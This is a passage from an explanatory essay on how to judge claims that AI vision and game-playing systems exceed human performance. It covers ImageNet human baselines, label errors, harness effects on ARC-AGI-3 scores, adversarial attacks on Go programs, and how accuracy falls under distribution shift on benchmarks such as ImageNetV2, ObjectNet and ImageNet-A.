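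Some labels in machine vision can be checked without relying on people's judgement of the image. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and a laser can measure the distance that a network estimated from a photograph. But no such test can settle whether a picture shows a "restaurant", so ImageNet's labels rest on human opinion.

### The human baseline on ImageNet

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, February 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet's 1,000-class test, against 5.1% for people. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first published result to surpass human performance on that task. The test allowed five guesses per image, as in 2012.

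The 5.1% error rate came from the first of two annotators whom Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) compared with GoogLeNet, that year's winner, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, using an interface that showed 13 example photographs of each class. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. The researchers concluded that people need a lot of training to compete on this test.

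The 5.1% error rate comes from one person labelling 1,500 images, and its 95% margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points either way. The claimed lead was 0.16 points, or between two and three images out of 1,500. The 4.94% error rate came from six networks whose outputs He and colleagues combined. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation images, which is worse than the annotator's.

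Allowing five guesses also affects the comparison. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a network that cannot tell turtles apart can list all five and always be right. Many of the human errors came from not being able to tell similar species apart or not knowing that a class existed, neither of which has much to do with eyesight.

The average also hid large differences between classes. The combined networks made no errors in 113 classes, but they missed 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. He and colleagues wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognise easily. They made only the second kind of claim, that of a higher average on one test.

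Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent about a year on a more careful comparison.

1. Three of the researchers reviewed every distinct label that 72 networks had given to 40,683 images, 182,597 labels in all, and marked each one right or wrong. An image could have several right answers, such as "desk", "screen" and "coffee mug". This was true of 18.2% of the ImageNet validation images.
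2. Five of the researchers trained for the test on images outside it. They wrote a guide to the differences between similar classes, and a judge of dog shows helped with the hardest breeds.
3. Each of the five labelled 2,000 images, half of them from ImageNet. They could consult the guide and 100 example photographs of each class, and gave one answer per image. They took a median of 26 seconds over each.

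The table gives accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet images. FixRes, the best network in the study, was trained on ImageNet and a billion Instagram photographs.

| Observer | All images | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
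| Person D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

By this measure, all five people were better than the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The best network of 2020, FixRes, beat two of the five and came close to the others. But 118 of the 1,000 classes are dogs, a far larger share than dogs make up of what people usually see. Without the dog classes, Person B overtakes FixRes, and on objects alone all five people do. Whether the network "exceeds human judgement" therefore depends partly on how many dog breeds ImageNet's creators happened to include. The other 1,000 images came from a later re-collection of ImageNet, and on these the people kept their accuracy while the networks lost some of theirs.

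The people tested had some advantages. They were co-authors with weeks of practice, and three of them had helped decide which answers counted as right on these same images, although they then avoided the images for six months. Persons D and E had not seen the images before and still scored slightly higher than the best network. Untrained people would surely have done much worse. "Human level" on ImageNet therefore covers a wide range of accuracy, and a claim that a system has passed it means little without a description of the people tested.

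The ImageNet labels used to score vision systems contain errors. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for 150 of 10,000 images (1.5%), no annotator could find the labelled object in the picture. Expert reviewers found far more mistakes, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates from their work that closer to 20% of the validation labels are wrong. The gap probably reflects how strictly each group judged a label, since it's easier to agree that a picture contains no dog than to agree on the breed.

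Errors like these matter more as networks improve, and they are especially common in tests made from images that networks get wrong. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong and a network errs on 10% of the correctly labelled images. If it names the mislabelled images correctly, it will appear to fail on those 5% and on another 9.5% whose labels are right. About a third of the images in a "hard" test made from these apparent failures would have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates from human checks that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a real benchmark of this kind, are wrong.

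Networks have continued to improve since 2020. According to *When does dough become a bagel?*, the best ones exceed 97% when any valid label counts, which is about the level of Person E. Reviewers of the remaining mistakes decided that nearly half were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. The second premise of the argument from design therefore now has good support on ImageNet if it means that networks are more accurate on average than most people, but it is still false if it means that they are right wherever people are.

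### A test whose result depends on the software around the model

A more recent claim concerns GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. This is probably harder to match than a typical participant's performance, because it excludes everyone who failed the level.

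According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses (the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

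| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a very large improvement.

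Either harness is defensible. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning may measure the handicap it imposes more than the model's ability, much as Firestone warned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made this case for GPT-5.6 Sol before Astra's release. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and now reports both results. For a buyer, the relevant score comes from the setup the product uses, because the model and its software exceed the human baseline together.

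With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. This is a stronger result than a higher average, and it comes close to the third claim, at least against the median successful player. The games were unfamiliar to the model, so they are better evidence about new conditions than more ImageNet photographs would be. But ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

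### Superhuman Go programs that lose

In the board game Go, a machine can be far better than people on average and still fail in ways that people would avoid. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, plays much better than the best professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

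The adversary was trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues restricted when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary against the modified program. This one led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training it used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against the program at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

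The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single scale of strength therefore doesn't describe all of these players. Strong human players have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

These defeats led to an argument about what "superhuman" means. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disputes the label because strong human players can beat the best programs. KataGo easily qualifies if the word means winning more games against ordinary opposition, but not if it means never losing to a person who looks for a weakness. Somebody deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know which meaning the seller intends.

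In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair this weakness. KataGo's developer had already made the first repair by adding hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary and then trained KataGo against it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. After each repair, they trained new adversaries.

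| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made examples, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The others were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to deal with, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed on the next.

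Each repaired program almost always beat the adversaries it had trained against, and new attacks took more computing power to find. More search also helped. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that one attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, though none of the defences they tried did so.

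Go programs should have been robust, since each turn allows only a limited set of moves and the programs train by playing against an opponent. But that opponent is a copy of the program, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this is the problem, since a copy is unlikely to exploit a weakness it shares. Image classifiers learn differently, so the ring attack doesn't predict how often they will fail. It does remove a common reason for confidence, the belief that a system that far outperforms people must no longer make simple mistakes.

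The limit on errors in use explains how both facts can be true. Dangerous ring positions are so rare in ordinary games that losing all of them would barely change KataGo's record. An opponent who steers every game towards one makes them far more common, and c then becomes too large for a good average to rule out frequent losses. As with altered photographs, this matters most where somebody gains from the failure.

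### When a difference from people is not a fault

People also use the design claim to defend networks against the evidence in the preceding sections that networks recognise silhouettes poorly and use patterns people cannot see. They argue that if the aim is to outdo people, there is no reason to want networks to see as people do.

The defender is right that some difference is necessary. A machine can only be more accurate than a person if it disagrees with that person on some items:

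machine's accuracy − person's accuracy = share only the machine gets right − share only the person gets right

Of the 258 images the second annotator labelled in the 2014 ImageNet comparison, GoogLeNet alone was right on 24 and the annotator alone on 8, so the network was ahead by 16 images, or 6.2 percentage points. If it had copied the annotator perfectly, it would have had no lead. Both were wrong on only 7 images, so a team that could always tell which of them to believe would have had an error rate of 2.7%, less than half of either one's. Combining a person and a network that make different errors can therefore reduce mistakes, provided there is a way to tell which one is right.

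Several findings support the defence. A network that shared people's bias in judging distance would be less accurate. Kleinberg's model was useful in exactly the cases where it disagreed with the judges. Astra solved the levels while recording the state of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own, which hardly any human player would do. In each case there was a way to check the machine's results without asking whether it worked as a person would.

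A machine vision system's departure from human perception is harmless or beneficial if an independent check, such as a measured distance or a later outcome, shows that it doesn't reduce accuracy in the conditions where the system is used, including rare ones. A network that finds tumours from a texture no radiologist can see would meet this standard if biopsies confirmed its findings at the hospitals that use it, and kept confirming them after the hospitals changed scanners.

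The reply fails when human perception determines the right answer. "Cup" means the kind of thing people call a cup, so a network that applies the word to an image no person would accept has made a mistake, however high its average score. Road signs are similar, because drivers respond to what they see. If everyone else at a junction can still read a stop sign with a sticker on it, a car whose network reads it as a speed limit sign is wrong.

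A system that relies on shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, does not exceed human judgement, because shortcuts lead to answers that are wrong by any standard. A high score on photographs like those used in training cannot show whether an unfamiliar cue is a discovery or a shortcut, because either would produce a high score.

Tseng and colleagues used human ability in a way that avoids most of this dispute. One of their criteria for a robust Go program was that nobody could make it commit a losing blunder that a person would not commit. This makes human judgement the minimum standard but lets the program play in any style, including ones no person would think of. A carmaker could adopt the same rule by testing whether its network ever misses a pedestrian whom an attentive driver would see, regardless of which features the network uses.

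Anyone who relies on the defence also gives up part of the argument from likeness. If a network detects pedestrians by cues that people don't use, a driver's ability to see them at dusk is no reason to expect that the network can detect them too, so the carmaker has to test it at dusk.

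## How accuracy falls when test images differ from training images

The third premise of the argument from design is that a system which beats people on the test also beats them in use. The heavy snow example showed how this could fail, but its figures were invented. Since 2019, researchers have measured the fall in accuracy by testing networks trained on ImageNet with new sets of images that differ from ImageNet in a known way.

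### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part changes between training and use, and which stays the same.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
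| Covariate shift | Which images turn up, P(x) | The right label for a given image, P(y given x) | A network trained on daytime street photographs receives night-time ones. A cyclist is still a cyclist. |
| Label shift | How common each class is, P(y) | What each class looks like, P(x given y) | A wildlife camera moves to a wood with fewer foxes. The foxes look the same. |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given image, P(y given x) | Possibly the images themselves | A picture of a round black-and-white ball is a "football" in Britain and a "soccer ball" in the United States. |

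Covariate shift would have little effect on the accuracy of a network that had learned the right label for every possible image, but training does not ensure that a network learns all these labels.

Label shift can cause errors even in a network that learned its training data perfectly. Suppose half the training photographs showed foxes and half showed dogs, and a blurred picture favours "fox" by 4 to 1. The network correctly gives "fox" a probability of 80%. In a wood where foxes make up 5% of the foxes and dogs, the odds become 4 × 5/95, or about 0.21, so the right probability is 17%. The network will keep answering "fox" until someone adjusts its outputs for the new frequencies, which is easy if the operator knows them.

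Under concept shift, a network that has learned the old labels better will be wrong more consistently wherever the labels have changed. Real changes usually mix the three types. The ImageNet tests mainly measure covariate shift, since they keep ImageNet's classes and change the pictures.

### Fog, blur and noise added by computer

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each is applied at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. Researchers are not supposed to train networks on these corruptions, because earlier experiments had found that training on one kind of blur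 did not prepare a network for others.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) AlexNet's error rate on the same images:

corruption error for c = 100 × [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

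ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 76.7, which means it made roughly 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs. On the original photographs it made 45% fewer errors (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage was about half as large on the corrupted ones. The advantage also varied with the type of corruption. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57 for brightness changes but 89 for glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass.

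Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much corrupting the photographs raised each network's error rate. By this measure, networks barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet. The later networks made fewer errors on corrupted photographs mainly because they made fewer errors on clean ones.

The benchmark gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, but Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world. Those frequencies depend on where the camera is, so the operator of a camera in a snowy region would need to recalculate the average with more weight on snow and frost.

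### A second sample collected by the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the original ImageNet test set. They tried to change as little as possible.

1. They searched the photo site Flickr for each of the 1,000 classes, using similar queries and photographs uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's.
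2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that contained the target class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and some original ImageNet pictures were mixed in.
3. For each class, they chose ten new pictures so that the share of workers selecting them matched the original pictures as closely as possible. They then removed incorrect images by hand.

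Every network did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best network's drop in five-guess accuracy equaled about five years of progress on the original test.

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is only about one point. The results also count against overfitting to the test. Engineers had used the same test images for years to decide which designs to keep, so some designs might have succeeded through lucky matches with those images. In that case, the newest networks should have gained little on fresh pictures. Instead, each additional point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

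The remaining possible explanation was the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using pictures that more workers had selected. For comparison, workers selected the original ImageNet pictures 71% of the time on average.

| How the researchers chose the new pictures | Average share of workers selecting them | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
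|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets are correctly labelled and come from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points. A network's accuracy on photographs of ImageNet's classes therefore depends heavily on how obvious the photographs are. A buyer would rarely know how obvious a test's photographs were.

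Some of the original drop may come from an error in matching the new pictures to the old ones. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that ten workers give only a noisy measure of how recognisable a picture is, and that matching on this measure let harder pictures into the new set. They estimated that only about 3.6 points of the drop remained after correcting for this. Still, a careful attempt to repeat the test had unintentionally produced a harder one. People in the comparison by Shankar and colleagues did about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones, so whatever made the new pictures harder for models affected people much less.

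### Household objects, hard cases and artwork

For ObjectNet, Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph household objects with a phone app, deliberately varying the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. This breaks the usual associations, such as a teapot standing upright on a table. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 18,574 of ObjectNet's images belong to the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. Networks scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet.

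*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that this figure combines two tasks, because many of the photographs contain several objects and a network has to find the right one as well as recognise it. Cropping each photograph to the labelled object raises accuracy, but *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that even on generous assumptions cropping would recover about 30 points, leaving a gap of at least 15. Clutter may explain much of the original drop, but probably not all.

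ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a network failed on them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes and discarded those that ResNet-50 recognised. They then removed repetitive errors and picked clear, valid images by hand. They began with 81,413 dragonfly photographs, for example. The network filter left 8,925, removing repetitive errors left 1,452, and the researchers kept 80. They chose classes that are hard to confuse, so that an error, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, would be serious.

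Ordinary networks usually exceed 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the classes in ImageNet-A, and the researchers estimated that the graduate students who built ImageNet-A would score about 90% on it. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, even though it was not used to filter the images, so different networks share many weaknesses. Some involve shortcuts, such as answering "hummingbird" for a picture of a hummingbird feeder.

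A score of 2% exaggerates the network's failure, because the filter had already removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures, including all those that ResNet-50 got right. The score measures one network's performance on another network's mistakes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones improved very quickly. Among the most accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. So a test filtered like this can look extremely hard at first and become easy within a few years.

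Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A network trained on those classes has no correct label for these pictures, so its confidence should be low. The researchers chose pictures that ResNet-50 labelled confidently, and DenseNet-121's confidence was almost useless for distinguishing them from pictures of things in the 1,000 classes. This matters in practice because a camera will eventually photograph something its network has no label for.

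ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduces it and reports that artificially varying the training images improved accuracy on renditions and on photographs with real blur. One such method, combined with others, outperformed a network trained on 1,000 times as much labelled data. These results fit the evidence that ordinary ImageNet training encourages networks to rely on surface detail, which a sculpture does not reproduce.

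### Predicting the drop from the original score

Recht's networks differed greatly in design, yet their scores on the two tests lay almost on a straight line:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how such a pattern could arise. Each picture has a difficulty, d, and each network has a skill, s. The probability that the network is right is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. If difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

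accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracy on each test gives two quantities that both increase linearly with s, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line.

Suppose that σ is zero in both tests and that the new pictures are all 0.34 units harder. AlexNet would fall from 56.5% to 43.0%, and the best network from 82.9% to 72.9%. The measured results were 44.0% and 72.2%, so the same small increase in difficulty reproduces both drops fairly well. It also explains why the better network lost less, since that network is skilled enough to still get most of the slightly harder pictures right. Recht and colleagues stress that they do not present the model as the true explanation.

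The line affects how to measure robustness. If a new training method raises accuracy on both tests, it may only have moved the network further along the line, as any improvement in accuracy would. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy above what the line predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the original test

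For example, a network that scores 76.8% on ImageNet should score about 65% on ImageNetV2. If it scores 72% instead, its effective robustness is about 7 points. A network that scores exactly what its ImageNet accuracy predicts has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Positive effective robustness isn't enough to make a training method worthwhile. One of Taori's tests used short video clips and scored each network on the frame it handled worst among nearly identical ones. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But for networks of the ResNet-50 design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on these worst frames by an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary training. The adversarially trained networks were more consistent from frame to frame but less accurate overall.

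Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, a line predicting accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the original test set accounted for at least 95% of the variation between ordinary networks, when accuracy was plotted on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Most methods designed to improve robustness left networks on or near this line. Effective robustness, meaning accuracy above what the line predicts, had a correlation on ImageNetV2 of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A good score on ImageNet-C, which tests artificial corruptions, is therefore weak evidence that a network will be accurate on new photographs. However, *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that training on artificially varied images did help on ImageNet-R, so the benefit seems to depend on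 the kind of change.

Larger training sets were the main exception in 2020, but the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million pictures that Google collected was 0.23 points below it.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar relations for satellite images and wildlife photographs, but weaker ones for some artificial corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relation can reverse when wrong labels in the training data are combined with many irrelevant features, so that the networks that score best on the original test score worst on the shifted one. Shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass, can have the same effect.

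Where the line holds, it supports part of the third premise. If one network is more accurate than another on the original test, it will probably also be more accurate on the new one, although both will do worse than their original scores suggest. But the line describes networks, and there is no reason to expect a person's scores to fall on it. A network can be slightly more accurate than a person on ImageNet but less accurate than the same person on ImageNetV2, because the network's accuracy drops while the person's stays about the same.

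### Why CLIP departed from the line

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP was far above the line. Alec Radford and colleagues had trained it on captioned pictures from the web, not specifically on ImageNet. To classify a photograph, CLIP converts it into a list of numbers, does the same for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picks the phrase whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. The largest version was as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-101, a network trained only on ImageNet, and much more accurate on the other tests.

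| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Recht's formula predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2 for both. ResNet-101 was almost exactly on the line, while CLIP's effective robustness was 5.7 points.

Scores have risen further since then and are now far above the very low ones of 2019. Meta's Perception Encoder, a 2025 network of the same general type, reached 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2, 88.2% on ObjectNet and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A, networks no longer trail the 90% estimated for people. ImageNetV2 is now the hardest of the three shifted tests for this network, probably because it includes all 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, while the other two use fewer and more distinct ones.

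CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, any of which could have explained its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately by varying the size of the training set, the source of the images, the use of text in training and in testing, and the loss function. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr captions of ImageNet photographs so that they could train on the same images with and without language. Captions added little robustness, and the main cause was the greater diversity of the training images.

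This result may be because diverse images taught CLIP to recognise objects in conditions absent from its training data, or because its training data from the web already included the test conditions. For example, a sketch of a dog is out-of-distribution for ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet's mostly photographic images, but it may be quite ordinary for CLIP because the web is full of such sketches.

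Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the second reading in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). CLIP's training data is private, so they used LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They removed images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images did, then trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so near-copies of the test images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

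But removing the closest matches to a test sketch still leaves many other sketches in the training set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles instead. They built one training set of only natural photographs and another of only renditions. CLIP trained on photographs alone did much worse on renditions, and they concluded that exposure to the relevant style explained a large part of CLIP's apparent generalisation.

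The two results are compatible. CLIP can generalise within a style without having seen a picture much like the test picture, but it depends heavily on having seen the style itself. The later experiment is more informative for deciding whether to trust a network in new conditions, because a new condition, such as a new type of camera, often affects every picture.

This also makes effective robustness harder to interpret. The line relates accuracy on familiar pictures to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and for a network trained on ImageNet it is clear which are which. For CLIP, both tests may contain familiar kinds of picture, so being above the line doesn't show that it copes better with unfamiliar ones. LAION-C, a later test, uses distortions chosen to be rare even on the web. It is therefore worth checking what the training data covered. Web images include plenty of snow and bad lighting, but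 probably very few pictures from inside a particular factory's inspection machine.

### Everyday distortions and current vision-language models

Many current vision-language models build on image networks trained in a similar way to CLIP. In *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026), Saxena, Suglia and Minervini tested how well 11 vision-language models answered questions about distorted pictures. The models had 4 to 30 billion weights and came from four families whose weights are public. The benchmark used 42 distortions at three levels of severity and seven without levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 conditions. The main results are averages over nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

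The multiple-choice questions came from MMBench, which mostly depends on seeing the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which requires university-level knowledge. When the researchers asked the questions without the pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision.

Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the low-severity distortions lowered the MMBench score by no more than one point. Heavy JPEG compression lowered scores by only 0.3 points for models from the Qwen family and 0.6 points for those from the InternVL family. Fog, frost, rain and snow were not among the five most harmful distortions on MMBench for any of the nine models at any severity.

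Accuracy fell most under distortions that disturb the fine layout of a picture. The worst was upsampling, which enlarges the picture and fills in the new pixels by interpolation. At its highest setting, it lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, reduced it by 23 to 29 points at its highest setting. Glass blur at its lowest setting lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, more than most other distortions did at their highest. Yet increasing the glass blur often reduced the loss. For the Qwen family, the loss fell from 7.0 points at low severity to 5.6 and then 4.1 as severity increased.

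Someone who rates distorted pictures by how bad they look may therefore misjudge which ones will cause errors, the same mistake as in the argument from likeness. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these models divide a picture into patches, since upsampling and glass blur disrupt the pattern within each patch, whereas a change of brightness preserves it. They did not test this explanation.

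Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1. These figures should be treated with some caution because the researchers kept the original questions and answers. If a question is about the colour of a car, inverting the colours changes the correct answer, so a model that accurately describes the new colour is marked wrong. Mirroring a picture causes the same problem for questions about left and right, but upsampling and glass blur do not.

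Larger models were not reliably more robust. In the table, the number before "B" is how many billions of weights the model has, and a drop is severe if it exceeds a tenth of the model's accuracy on undistorted pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on undistorted pictures (MMBench) | Largest drop, in points | Conditions with a severe drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 30.2 | 5.3% |
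| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 | 3.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 | 9.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 31.7 | 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 29.4 | 9.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 33.1 | 4.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 32.1 | 8.3% |

A model's family made more difference than its size. The smallest Qwen model had severe drops in less than half as many conditions as the largest InternVL model. Size helped slightly on MMBench, where a tenfold increase in weights within a family went with an average loss 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller, though each trend rests on only two or three models. On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen model lost more than the smallest, partly because it made more use of the pictures and so had more accuracy to lose. Two Qwen models designed to write out their reasoning still lost about 30 points on MMBench when images were upsampled.

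The study did not include much larger commercial models, which might do better. Software often resizes pictures before a model receives them. An operator using a model like those tested can reduce part of the risk with little effort by measuring accuracy with the exact resizing method the product uses, and measuring it again whenever an update changes that method.

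## People and networks compared on distorted and unusual images

The first premise of the argument from likeness is that human vision stays reliable in new conditions. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues point out that people who have never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise the objects at a carnival parade. They also measured this ability in 12 laboratory experiments, comparing 82,880 answers from people with those of three networks trained on ImageNet.

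Each experiment altered photographs in one way, for example by blurring or rotating them, removing the colour, lowering the contrast or adding noise. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and chose one of 16 everyday categories.

People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better with low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. Their accuracy also fell as the distortions became stronger, so human vision is robust only within limits. But many of the distortions were artificial and would have been new to everyone, so familiarity alone cannot explain how well people coped.

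When the networks failed, they tended to give the same few answers. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture as a bottle, whatever it showed. People's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

### Training on one kind of noise

An obvious remedy is to train networks on distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 networks and found that a network trained on a single distortion far outperformed people on that distortion.

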